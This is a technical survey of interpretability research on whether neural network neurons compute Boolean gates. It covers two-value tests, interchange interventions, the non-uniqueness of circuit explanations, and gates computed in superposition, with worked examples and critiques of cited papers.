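Gradient descent can't differentiate through random choices, so during training the model uses weighted averages instead. A unit that is 90% AND and 10% OR outputs 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 over its truth table. Because the unit takes three different values, it fails the two-value test. After training, Li and colleagues decode the model by keeping only the highest-weighted option at each choice, which gives an ordinary circuit.

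Their paper is unclear about which version solved 97.1% of the tasks. According to one passage in the appendix, accuracy was calculated from the model's predictions, thresholded at 0.5, and decoding was done after training, which suggests the averaged model. But a table in the same appendix lists decoding as part of evaluation.

The averaged model can compute functions that the decoded circuit can't. In the appendix's implementation, each layer before the last has many gates but passes only two values to the next layer. After decoding, each of those values comes from a single gate. The two first-layer gates that are used have two inputs each, so the final answer can depend on at most four input bits, however deep the circuit is.

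Such a circuit can't even compute a majority vote of three inputs. To cover all three, one first-layer gate would have to read, say, x1 and x2, and the other x1 and x3. The vote is x2 AND x3 when x1 is off, which is true on one of four rows, and x2 OR x3 when x1 is on, which is true on three. But for any fixed x1, each gate must copy or negate its other input, so switching x1 can only reorder the four combinations that the gates pass on and can't change how many of them lead to a true answer.

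The averaged model can easily compute the majority vote by averaging copies of x1, x2 and x3, which gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and applying a threshold of 0.5. Training gradually pushes each choice toward a single option, so the averaged model and the decoded circuit may well agree on most tasks. But if the 97.1% belongs to the averaged model, the paper pairs that model's accuracy with the decoded circuit's two-value score. Running the decoded circuits on every row would show whether they also reach 97.1%.

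The model's smoothed gates add to the problem. To train the SBC, Li and colleagues needed versions of the sixteen gates that also accept inputs between 0 and 1, and they compared three kinds. In that comparison, the SBC solved 87% of the tasks with the kind they chose, which is based on Gaussian curves, and only 57% with a kind that matches the original gates exactly on binary inputs. With a curve width of 0.5, the Gaussian version of AND outputs about 0.01, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.78 on the four binary rows. So unless the curves are very narrow, an AND unit in the averaged model fails the two-value test even after training has settled on AND.

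The final model also omits the first step of the sampling procedure, the choice of input bits and negations, because the best settings left it out. Instead, for each task, Li and colleagues use the truth table to find the pairs of inputs that are most informative about the answer, and make the first layer more likely to choose them. In an early round of tuning, the best settings that favored these pairs and omitted the first step solved 86.5% of tasks. The best settings in a separate round, which kept the first step and did not favor these pairs, solved 75%.

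### Gates that only copy

A unit designed to be a gate may still not combine two inputs, because the sixteen two-input gates include constants, copies and negations. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks where every node outputs exactly −1 or 1, so every node passes the two-value test. Their algorithm searches for weights and node values that satisfy a set of constraints, rather than using gradient descent. One constraint keeps each node's weighted sum at least a certain distance, called the margin, away from zero.

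The margin limits how many inputs a node can depend on. Suppose a node has m inputs and the squares of its weights add up to m. If the node depends on n of its inputs, each of those inputs needs a weight at least as large as the margin, or that input could never change the sign of the sum. Elser and Lal set the margin to √(m/σ) for a chosen σ. The squares of those n weights then add up to at least n·m/σ, and since they can't exceed m, n is at most σ.

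With σ = 3, a node can depend on one input or three, but not exactly two, because the one with the larger weight would always decide the sign. A node that depends on one input copies or negates it, and a node that depends on three computes their majority vote. Every node also has a constant input, and if that is one of the three, the majority vote becomes an AND or an OR of the other two. The limit is guaranteed only if the training data include every combination of the relevant inputs.

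In their smallest example, Elser and Lal trained a network of 12 nodes on the complete multiplication table for two-bit numbers. The network learned the table perfectly. Eight of its nodes compute AND, one computes OR, and three only copy a value from the layer below. So a quarter of the nodes do no logic, even though all 12 pass the test. The copies are useful because a value from a lower layer can reach a higher one only through the layers between them.

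Elser and Lal also compared their method with standard ReLU networks on data from random circuits with five layers of 32 gates, half of which only copied a value. With more than 256 training examples, their networks appeared to be approaching 100% accuracy on new inputs, while the ReLU networks did not.

The ReLU networks did better at predicting one step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same rule. Each new cell was x XOR (y OR z), where x, y and z were the old values of the cell and its two neighbours. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the networks learned the rule perfectly from 96 examples. Most two-input gates in a first layer need the weights on their other inputs to be near zero, and the penalty pushes unneeded weights toward zero. That makes these networks good candidates for a count of two-valued neurons, but Elser and Lal don't report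 one.

### Removing trivial gates

*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains much larger networks of two-input gates to classify images. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of 16 candidates, each of which combines a gate with two specific inputs. Once the mixture settles on one candidate, the method replaces the other 15 with new random ones, so that training can still find a better one. By the end of training, often more than 90% of neurons have a single dominant candidate.

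Wang and colleagues measure a network's real size by removing redundant gates. They merge all constants into a single source, replace copies with direct connections, absorb negations into neighbouring gates, and delete every gate that has no path to the output. This removes about half of each network. A model that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.38% accuracy goes from 520,000 neurons to 251,000 operations, and their largest model for classifying small photographs goes from 2.33 million to 1.08 million. They don't report how many gates of each kind were removed.

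A similar cleanup would make counts for MLPs more informative. We could list the two-valued neurons, remove those that are constant or don't affect the output, and report copies separately from gates that combine two or more inputs. The remaining share would come much closer to measuring what people usually mean by neurons that compute gates.

Wang and colleagues also give a sense of how much decoding can reduce accuracy. They compared networks decoded all at once after training with networks decoded layer by layer during training, so that the later layers could adapt. On the photographs, their smallest model's final accuracy was 60.7% with the first method and 62.9% with the second. Their tasks are harder than the truth tables, but the result is another reason to measure the SBC's accuracy after decoding.

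### AND units in a language model

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built logic units into a language model with 125 million parameters. In each of the model's 12 feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately, Oskin replaced a quarter of the ordinary neurons, measured by parameters, with pairs of units that compute A·B and A·(1 − B). A and B are sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1, so the units act as graded versions of "A and B" and "A and not B". Their outputs generally take many values and would fail the two-value test, but the units have the form of two-input gates.

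The form doesn't guarantee that both inputs matter. If B stays at 0.5, both units output A/2, and the pair works like a single ordinary neuron. Oskin found informative two-input logic only in the first layer. The average value of B was 0.48 there and between 0.50 and 0.51 in the deeper layers the paper lists.

These averages are weak evidence, because B would also average 0.5 if it were 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Measuring how much B varied when A was on was more direct. In the first layer, 221 of the 257 active units showed almost no variation, and only three were in the upper half of the measured range. In the seventh layer, only five units were active, and none showed any real variation. By a stricter standard, fewer than ten units in the whole model clearly computed two-input logic. One of them separated common function words and punctuation from content words.

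The logic units still contributed 30% to 47% of the feedforward output in every layer listed, mostly by acting as ordinary one-input neurons. Oskin also tried to train models with a larger share of logic units, but every model with more than half eventually became unstable. One whose feedforward layers contained only logic units failed after about 16,000 training steps, so there is no all-logic version to use as a control.

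The amount of two-input logic in the units also depends on the task. In the language model, the average of A·B in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the training text. Oskin also trained small networks of the same units to compute the parity of their input bits. In 15 runs with seven to nine bits, the share of units doing two-input logic jumped from 0.6% to 47.5% just as the networks learned the task. The truth-table tasks of Li and colleagues resemble parity more than text prediction, so the scarcity of logic in the language model is weak evidence about their MLPs.

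## Testing whether the network uses a neuron as a gate

To test whether a network uses a neuron as a gate, we have to change the neuron's output and see whether and how the network's answer changes. Counting the neuron's values and matching them to a gate don't show what later layers do with its output. Later layers may ignore a neuron that computes AND perfectly. They may also respond only to whether a neuron's output is above some level, and so treat it as a gate even though it fails the two-value test. Li and colleagues don't report changing neurons' outputs in their MLPs, so we don't know how many of their two-valued neurons the networks use as gates.

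### Replacing a neuron with its gate

One way to run this test is to binarize the neuron's output and choose one value to stand for true and another for false. A natural choice is the neuron's average output over the true rows and its average over the false rows. We then run the network with these values in place of the neuron's real outputs and count the rows where the network's answer changes.

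For example, the XOR network of Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart outputs ReLU(c − 2a), where c counts how many inputs are on and a computes AND. The table shows the effect of replacing c, where we count any network output of at least 0.5 as true.

| Replacement for c | Values passed on | Network's outputs | Wrong rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | None |
| OR | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 0 | None |
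| AND | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 2 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 | (0,0) |
| A constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | (0,0) |

The neuron takes three values, but the network's answers depend only on whether its value is above zero. OR is therefore a fair description of the neuron's role, while AND describes it no better than a constant does.

The test needs a control that fixes the neuron at a constant, because replacing an already two-valued neuron with its own gate changes nothing, even when the network's output doesn't depend on that neuron. Fixing it at a constant shows whether the output depends on the neuron's value. In this network, fixing a at 0 makes the answer wrong at (1,1), and fixing it at 1 makes the answer wrong at (0,1) and (1,0), so the network does use its AND neuron.

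The constant should also be a value the neuron normally takes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 selected neurons to zero in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they took on other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their outputs barely varied between questions. The model relied on a steady signal from them, much like a bias, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

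Replacement also works on parts larger than a neuron. In an early example, *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) translates whole ReLU networks into logic. Since ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z, a network's output can be written as nested maximums and minimums of linear functions. A maximum is at least zero if any of its terms is, so it becomes an OR, and a minimum is at least zero if all of its terms are, so it becomes an AND. The resulting circuit gives the same true/false label as the network, but its parts are classifiers of the input and don't correspond to individual neurons.

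Snyder and Vishwanath applied this to networks that separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. One network, trained on only 1,000 images, labelled all of them correctly but only 78% of new images. In its circuit, they found a component that seemed to exclude Fours. It had apparently memorized the training examples, because the network mislabelled none of the Fours it had trained on but 45% of new ones. They replaced the component with a separate network trained to tell Fours from the digits 5–9. Errors on new Fours fell to 9%, and overall accuracy rose to 83%.

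The improvement appeared where the paper's interpretation of the component predicted, which is good evidence for that interpretation. But this is a single repair, and the paper reports no replacements of other components for comparison. The circuits also differed between training runs, and the ones shown were chosen partly by whether they fit on a page.

### Swapping in a value from another input

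An *interchange intervention* tests a neuron's role using only activation values that the network produces. It requires a proposed circuit and two inputs, called the base and the source.

1. Run the network on the source and record the neuron's output.
2. Run the network on the base, but give the neuron the recorded output.
3. Do the same in the proposed circuit, swapping the value of the gate that the neuron is supposed to compute.
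4. Compare the two final answers.

The share of base–source pairs on which the answers agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). With two binary inputs there are 16 pairs.

For the XOR network, suppose the proposed circuit is (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2), and neuron c computes the OR. With (0,0) as the base and (1,1) as the source, the swap raises c from 0 to 2 and leaves a at 0, so the network outputs 2, which counts as true. In the circuit, the OR becomes true and the AND stays false, so the output is also true. The outputs agree on the other 15 pairs too, which gives an IIA of 1. Matching a to the AND and swapping it also gives an IIA of 1. If we instead match c to the AND, the outputs agree on only 6 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.375.

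Scores below 1 are harder to judge. Suppose another XOR network contains an AND neuron with no outgoing weights. Swapping its value never changes the network's answer, but the neuron still agrees with the circuit on 11 of 16 pairs (69%), because the circuit predicts no change on those pairs. The neuron scores zero on the five pairs where the circuit predicts a change, so reporting those pairs separately is useful.

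### Counting every explanation that fits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a neuron that passes such tests as an AND gate must be an AND gate and nothing else. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept each subnetwork that still gave the right answer on every row. They then looked for gate labels for the remaining neurons. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a logical formula for the task and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

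The gate labels in the circuit-first search had to form a *consistent mapping*. A mapping assigns each neuron's possible outputs to 0 or 1. It is consistent if the bit assigned to a neuron's output always matches the result of applying the proposed gate to the bits of the neurons that feed into it. In the network above, labelling c as OR and a as AND is consistent, but labelling both as AND is not, because both bits would then be 0 at (0,0) and at (0,1), where the network gives different outputs.

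Their main example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent gate labellings each, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first search they tried only two formulas, and both fit perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches on many networks, most of which had three neurons in each hidden layer and were trained to compute a single gate.

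| What they varied | Labelled subnetworks | Placements of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer, from 2 to 5 | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Gates learned at once, from 1 to 6 | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change |
| Noise in the training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | Average stayed at 9.9 |
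| Uneven mix of training inputs | Rose | No clear change |
| Training to a lower error | Little change, except fewer at the highest error | Slightly fewer formulas at very low error |

In the experiments on layer width, no network had exactly one labelled subnetwork, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search covered only subnetworks with more than 30% of the components removed. Several explanations also fit some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

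The decline with more tasks is the most encouraging result because it suggests that a network with little spare capacity allows fewer rival explanations. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that explanations are also non-unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz changed three small language models' answers to two-step questions by overwriting 12 neurons chosen for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of those neurons were each enough to change which answer the model preferred.

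### Why so many labels fit

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one subnetwork from another XOR network. The list shows that the counts are large because the gate assigned to a neuron depends on the threshold. The subnetwork has two neurons in each hidden layer. One first-layer neuron is NAND if the threshold is −0.003 and NOR if it is 0.321. The other is NAND at 0.230 and NOR at 0.693.

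These thresholds imply that each neuron has at least three output levels, and that its output falls as more inputs turn on. A threshold below the middle level gives NAND, and one above it gives NOR. Labelling both neurons NAND, or both NOR, would lose information required for XOR. Either neuron can be the NAND as long as the other is the NOR, and each arrangement accounts for half of the 24 labellings.

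The rest of the ambiguity is in the later layers, and much of it comes from input combinations that never occur. If NOR is true, NAND is too, so a second-layer neuron never receives a false NAND and a true NOR. Two gates that differ only in that case fit the neuron equally well. For example, one second-layer neuron with its threshold at 0.397 can be read as either "NOT the first input" or the NOR of both.

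Many of the labellings therefore differ less than the count suggests. Merging those that use the same thresholds, and so give every neuron the same bit on every row, reduces the 24 to six. The remaining six do conflict, because they assign different truth tables to the same neurons. The average of 535.8 probably also includes many labellings that could be merged in this way.

Interchange interventions can settle some of the ambiguity by creating combinations of hidden values that don't normally occur. In the network ReLU(c − 2a), where c computes OR and a computes AND, the output neuron could be computing either c AND NOT a or c XOR a. These gates differ only when c is false and a is true, which no input produces. We can create that combination by running the network on (0,0) and giving a its value from (1,1). The network then outputs 0, which rules out XOR.

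But interchange can't always locate a gate. Consider an XOR network whose hidden neurons are h = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) and two copies, n1 and n2, of the NOR neuron ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and whose output is ReLU(h − n1 − n2). Over the four rows, h is 2, 1, 1 and 0, each copy is 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the output is 0, 1, 1 and 0. The natural circuit is NAND AND NOT NOR, with h as the NAND. We can place the NOR in n1, in n2, or in both together, and the IIA is 1 in each case. For example, if the base is (0,0) and the source is (1,1), changing n1 alone from 1 to 0 raises the network's output from 0 to 1, which matches the circuit's output.

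Calling a neuron an AND gate is therefore incomplete without specifying the threshold, what the neuron's inputs stand for, and which other neurons belong to the circuit. A two-valued neuron requires less specification because there is only one place to put the threshold. Its truth table over the network's inputs is then fixed, apart from the choice of which value means true. All four hidden neurons in the 24-labelling example have at least three levels, so none would pass the two-value test. Because the test is so strict, the labels of neurons that pass it are much less ambiguous.

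### Accepting several explanations or demanding more

Méloux and colleagues discuss two main responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Someone who adjusts a neuron to change the network's answer may not care that adjusting another neuron would have worked too. This is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but it means giving up on reading a network as a single circuit diagram.

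The other response is to add stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. In the three-neuron example, only placing the NOR in both copies would meet this requirement. Placing it in n1 alone would not, because changing n2 also changes the output.

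An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that deleting neurons can leave several explanations standing. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is A OR B. Deleting either one leaves every output unchanged, so A alone, B alone, and the pair all reproduce the network's outputs perfectly. Preferring smaller subnetworks doesn't help us choose between A and B. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B can't predict. When we intervene on both neurons, only the pair fits the results. If tests leave more than one candidate, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For gate labels, this would mean listing every gate that still fits each neuron.

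Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is achievable. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Neural networks may likewise have different explanations that make identical predictions. But researchers can set any internal value in a network, which they cannot do in most of physics, so they have more ways to tell competing explanations apart.

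### Restricting the permitted mappings

Later work shows that the results of such tests depend heavily on which mappings between network and circuit researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any mapping is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. An unrestricted mapping can be so complicated that it carries out the algorithm's computation itself.

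They also tested this on an MLP with 16 neurons per hidden layer, trained to decide whether two pairs of vectors both matched or both differed. Mappings that assigned each variable to its own set of neurons generally had the lowest IIA, and flexible non-linear mappings came close to the maximum. With the most flexible mapping, however, even untrained networks scored above 80%. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the mapping is simple or an untrained network scores much lower.

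The problem remains even if mappings must be linear, meaning that they treat a weighted combination of neurons as a single variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a mapping can join two unrelated combinations, one that differs between inputs but that the network doesn't use for the task, and another that affects the output. Swapping the joined variable then changes the answer as predicted, although the network itself never connects the two combinations.

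In a language model that adds two-digit numbers, swapping a variable that appeared to represent "carry the one" changed the tens digit as it should. But removing the two dimensions that contained the variable only lowered the share of correct sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on that variable to carry, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Removing a variable is therefore a useful check after a successful swap.

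Swapping the value of one whole neuron can't create this illusion, because the new value reaches the output only through the neuron's own weights. Giving each gate its own neuron is the most restrictive mapping, but Méloux and colleagues used it in their circuit-first search and still found hundreds of labellings for a typical subnetwork.

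## Gates computed by many neurons together

A layer can provide a gate that none of its neurons computes, because the next layer takes weighted sums of their outputs. In the XOR network discussed earlier, for example, the output neuron computes c − 2a, where c is a count and a is AND. If we change the bias of a from −1 to −0.5, we get a new neuron, b. Neither b nor c computes a gate, but a weighted sum of the two can still compute XOR.

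| Signal | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |
| c − 2a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |
| b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| 3c − 4b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |
| 2b − c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |
| 2c − 2b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |

In a layer with only b and c, both neurons take three values, so the two-value test finds no gates. But a neuron in the next layer can still receive exactly XOR, AND or OR as its input, depending on its weights.

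### More gates than neurons

Two neurons are enough for three gates here only because OR is the sum of AND and XOR. A layer that computes more unrelated gates than it has neurons will have some error. A feature is a property of the input, such as "x1 and x2 are both true". *Superposition* means representing or computing more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. It depends on sparsity, which means that only a few features are true at once, so they seldom interfere with each other.

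*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test problem, called universal AND. A network receives m binary inputs, of which at most s are on, and a single hidden layer must make the AND of every pair available. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs. An AND counts as available if some *linear readout*, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant, is within ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. If ε is below one half, thresholding the readout at 0.5 gives the exact answer.

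With no error allowed, the task needs at least one neuron per pair. Among the inputs with either no bits on or exactly two, each AND is true on just one, so no AND is a weighted sum of the others and a constant. Weighted sums of d neurons and a constant can produce at most d functions that are independent in this sense.

### Averaging over random subsets

Hänni and colleagues reduce the number of neurons needed by connecting each one to a random subset of the inputs. Each input to a neuron has weight 1 with probability p and weight 0 otherwise. The neuron's bias is −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its connected inputs are on. The readout for "x1 AND x2" is the average output of all neurons connected to both x1 and x2.

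Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, three of them on, and 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given input with probability p = 0.1. Each neuron receives about 100 inputs, which contain 4,950 pairs, so its output is weak evidence about any one pair. But about 100 neurons receive both x1 and x2, and the average of their outputs is much more informative about that pair.

| Which inputs are on | Expected readout for x1 AND x2 |
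|---|---|
| x1, x2 and one other | 1.1 |
| x1 and two others | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0.03 |

In the second row, a neuron that reads x1 and x2 is active only if it also reads one of the other two inputs that are on. Each of these two inputs raises the average by 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 will usually give the right answer, and the same 10,000 neurons are used for all 499,500 pairs. The random subsets will work poorly for some pairs, so guaranteeing the right answer for every pair and every permitted input requires more neurons.

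Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed s and large m, a width proportional to log⁸(m)/ε² is enough. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the eighth power makes the formula a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that log⁸ of a million is about 25 billion with base-2 logarithms. At ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The theorem establishes how the sufficient width grows, and smaller layers may work well without its guarantee.

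It also assumes that each input arrives on its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the width in the corresponding theorem rises to roughly √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The abstract instead gives m^(2/3), which matches the paper's result for deep circuits. Readout errors can build up with depth, so the deep version inserts layers that push each approximate value back toward 0 or 1.

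Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound on the number of neurons for a different version of the problem, in which one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given the right weights. There are at least m′! such lists, so the weights must hold about m′ log m′ bits to specify one. If each weight holds a constant number of bits and a layer of n neurons has n² weights, n must be at least proportional to √(m′ log m′). Their construction uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is close to this limit.

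The two results are compatible because the universal-AND task always requires the same pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A layer of n neurons can store a number of sparse features exponential in n, but the lower bound implies that, under Adler and Shavit's assumptions, the layer can compute at most about n²/log n features.

### The solution that training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal-AND task to see which circuit gradient descent would find. The main network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons, followed by a trained linear readout for every pair of inputs. In any given example, most pairs have neither input on, so Newgas weighted the training error to make the groups of pairs with zero, one and two inputs on count equally.

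The network solved the task with a different circuit from the theoretical one. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, assigned in no apparent pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron receives every input and contributes to every output, whereas a neuron in the construction of Hänni and colleagues has no connection to most inputs.

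For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their weights on those two inputs. The table gives each class's output when no other input is on and the bias is 0.05.

| Weights on x1 and x2 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: positive, negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2: negative, positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
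| C: both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND. Other weights on the same classes give other gates. For example, XOR is (20·B1 + 20·B2 − 40·C)/3. In a real input, the third active bit shifts each neuron's sum by 0.1 or −0.25, as much as x1 or x2 does. The readout works because it averages over hundreds of neurons in which that shift varies.

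Newgas estimates that the variance of this circuit's readout is proportional to s²/d, where d is the number of neurons. By the same approximate argument, the sparse construction does worse when few inputs are on, because it averages over far fewer neurons for each pair. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation across many neurons.

A shortage of neurons can't fully explain this design, because the network kept the dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair's AND its own. The circuit did depend on few inputs being on at once. With ten or more on, some networks, especially narrow ones, learned a crude sum of the two inputs or left the first layer close to its random starting weights.

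Training can produce sparse codes too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs that were usually zero. When trained on squared error, the network computed the ReLU perfectly for half the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well. Five to seven neurons then contributed to each ReLU, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve ReLUs.

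Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested this code by placing the activation values that one input produced on another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the one for the second input, so the choice of neurons identifies the input. The values in this task are continuous, so the neurons don't compute Boolean gates, but the code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. The kind of circuit that training finds seems to depend heavily on the task and the error measure.

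### Reading codes from the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that trained networks compute Boolean formulas through *feature channels*. A feature such as "x3 AND x11" has a set of neurons called its code. Every neuron in this code has positive weights on both x3 and x11 and a negative bias, so each computes a rough version of the AND. A neuron can belong to several codes, but two codes should share few neurons.

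Their introductory example is a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute an OR of eight two-input ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND, on 30,000 random inputs that each had two to six bits on. Among the hidden neurons with a positive output weight, the two inputs to each AND had nearly identical columns of weights.

The code for "x3 AND x11" had six neurons and the code for "x9 AND x13" had four, and the two codes shared two neurons. One neuron responded to four different ANDs. Such a neuron is active on many rows of the truth table, so with generic weights it fails the two-value test.

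Overlap creates false signals. For example, x3 and x4 belong to different ANDs, but two neurons read both inputs and respond when both are on. Neurons with negative output weights help cancel this false signal. One of them has positive weights on both x3 and x4, so it lowers the output when they are on together. Its weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs, so it responds much less when the AND of x3 and x11 is true.

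Adler and colleagues could often recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and paired each input with the input whose column of absolute weights correlated most strongly with its own. Taking absolute values helps because the weights for a true pair are similar in size, even in neurons where their signs differ. They tested networks of several sizes with ten random formulas each, and the method was nearly always right when the network had trained on enough examples to generalize well. The method is designed for formulas in which each input belongs to only one pair, so other formulas would need a different rule.

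To check that the codes weren't coincidences, they trained networks on ORs of four-input ANDs. For each AND, they counted the neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four of its inputs. With 64 hidden neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 such neurons. Random signs would give about two, since roughly 32 neurons have positive output weights and one in 16 of those would have positive weights on all four inputs. The excess shrank as the formulas grew longer.

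A simple estimate predicts when a network runs out of room for the codes. In a network with 32 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, about 16 neurons have positive output weights, and each of these has about 16 positive input weights. Each neuron can therefore take part in four ANDs without overlap, which gives 64 places in total, or two for each of 32 ANDs. The trained network used almost exactly two places per AND, and errors began to appear at about that point.

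These networks started to fail once the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't really superposition. The experiments are good evidence that training spreads gates over several neurons even when each gate could have its own, but weak evidence that training can fit more gates than neurons. Adler and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that gradient descent finds overlapping codes simply because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

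Networks trained on other tasks learned similar codes. When an AND included a negated input, the neurons in its code had a negative weight on that input. When the formula was an AND of ORs, the network learned an equivalent form, the negation of an OR of ANDs of negated inputs. In a network trained to detect four consecutive ones among 128 bits, an average of about 13 neurons coded for each position.

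For this last task, they also tried to detect the pattern using only the codes and the activations of the neurons with positive output weights. This method gave false alarms on 6.8% of inputs without the pattern and missed it on 7.7% of inputs with it, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the full network. The codes capture most of the computation, but the remaining neurons and the exact weights also affect the result.

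The truth-table tasks of Li, Kratsios and colleagues are also mostly ORs of ANDs, so the networks trained on them are good places to look for channels. A neuron that contributes to several ANDs in these networks would fail both the two-value test and an exact comparison of its raw outputs with a gate.

### Testing a layer with linear readouts

To look for gates at this level, we can record a layer's outputs on many inputs and fit a linear readout for each candidate gate by least squares. We can then score each readout on inputs not used for fitting, using its largest error and R², the share of the gate's variance that the readout explains.

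The readout may compute the gate itself. A readout with its own hidden layer can compute XOR directly from x1 and x2, so its success would show only that the layer being read preserves the inputs. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive readout can recover any property that is computable from the input.

Restricting ourselves to linear readouts helps, but a linear readout with a threshold can still compute a gate itself. Suppose a layer merely copies x1 and x2. The readout 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25 outputs −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 over the four rows of the truth table. Thresholded at 0.5, it is exactly AND. Even without the threshold, it has an R² of 2/3. XOR is a much cleaner test, because the best linear readout from the two inputs is a constant 0.5, with an R² of zero. For every candidate gate, we should therefore report how much better a readout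 from the layer does than one from the raw inputs.

The problem also occurs in large layers. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a vector that stores m bits in superposition, with k of them on, but none of their ANDs. They give each pairwise AND its own threshold unit. For a million bits with ten on, the leading terms of their formulas give a width of about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on the choice of threshold and how they count errors. With that many bits, a classifier could find about 500 billion ANDs in a layer that had computed none of them.

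A perfect readout can also be uninformative when the truth table is small. Four inputs give only 16 rows, so a layer of 16 neurons plus a constant can have enough independent columns to fit any of the 65,536 Boolean functions of those inputs exactly. Many of the networks that Li, Kratsios and colleagues trained are about this size, so a perfect readout for AND in one of them may not be evidence that its neurons compute AND.

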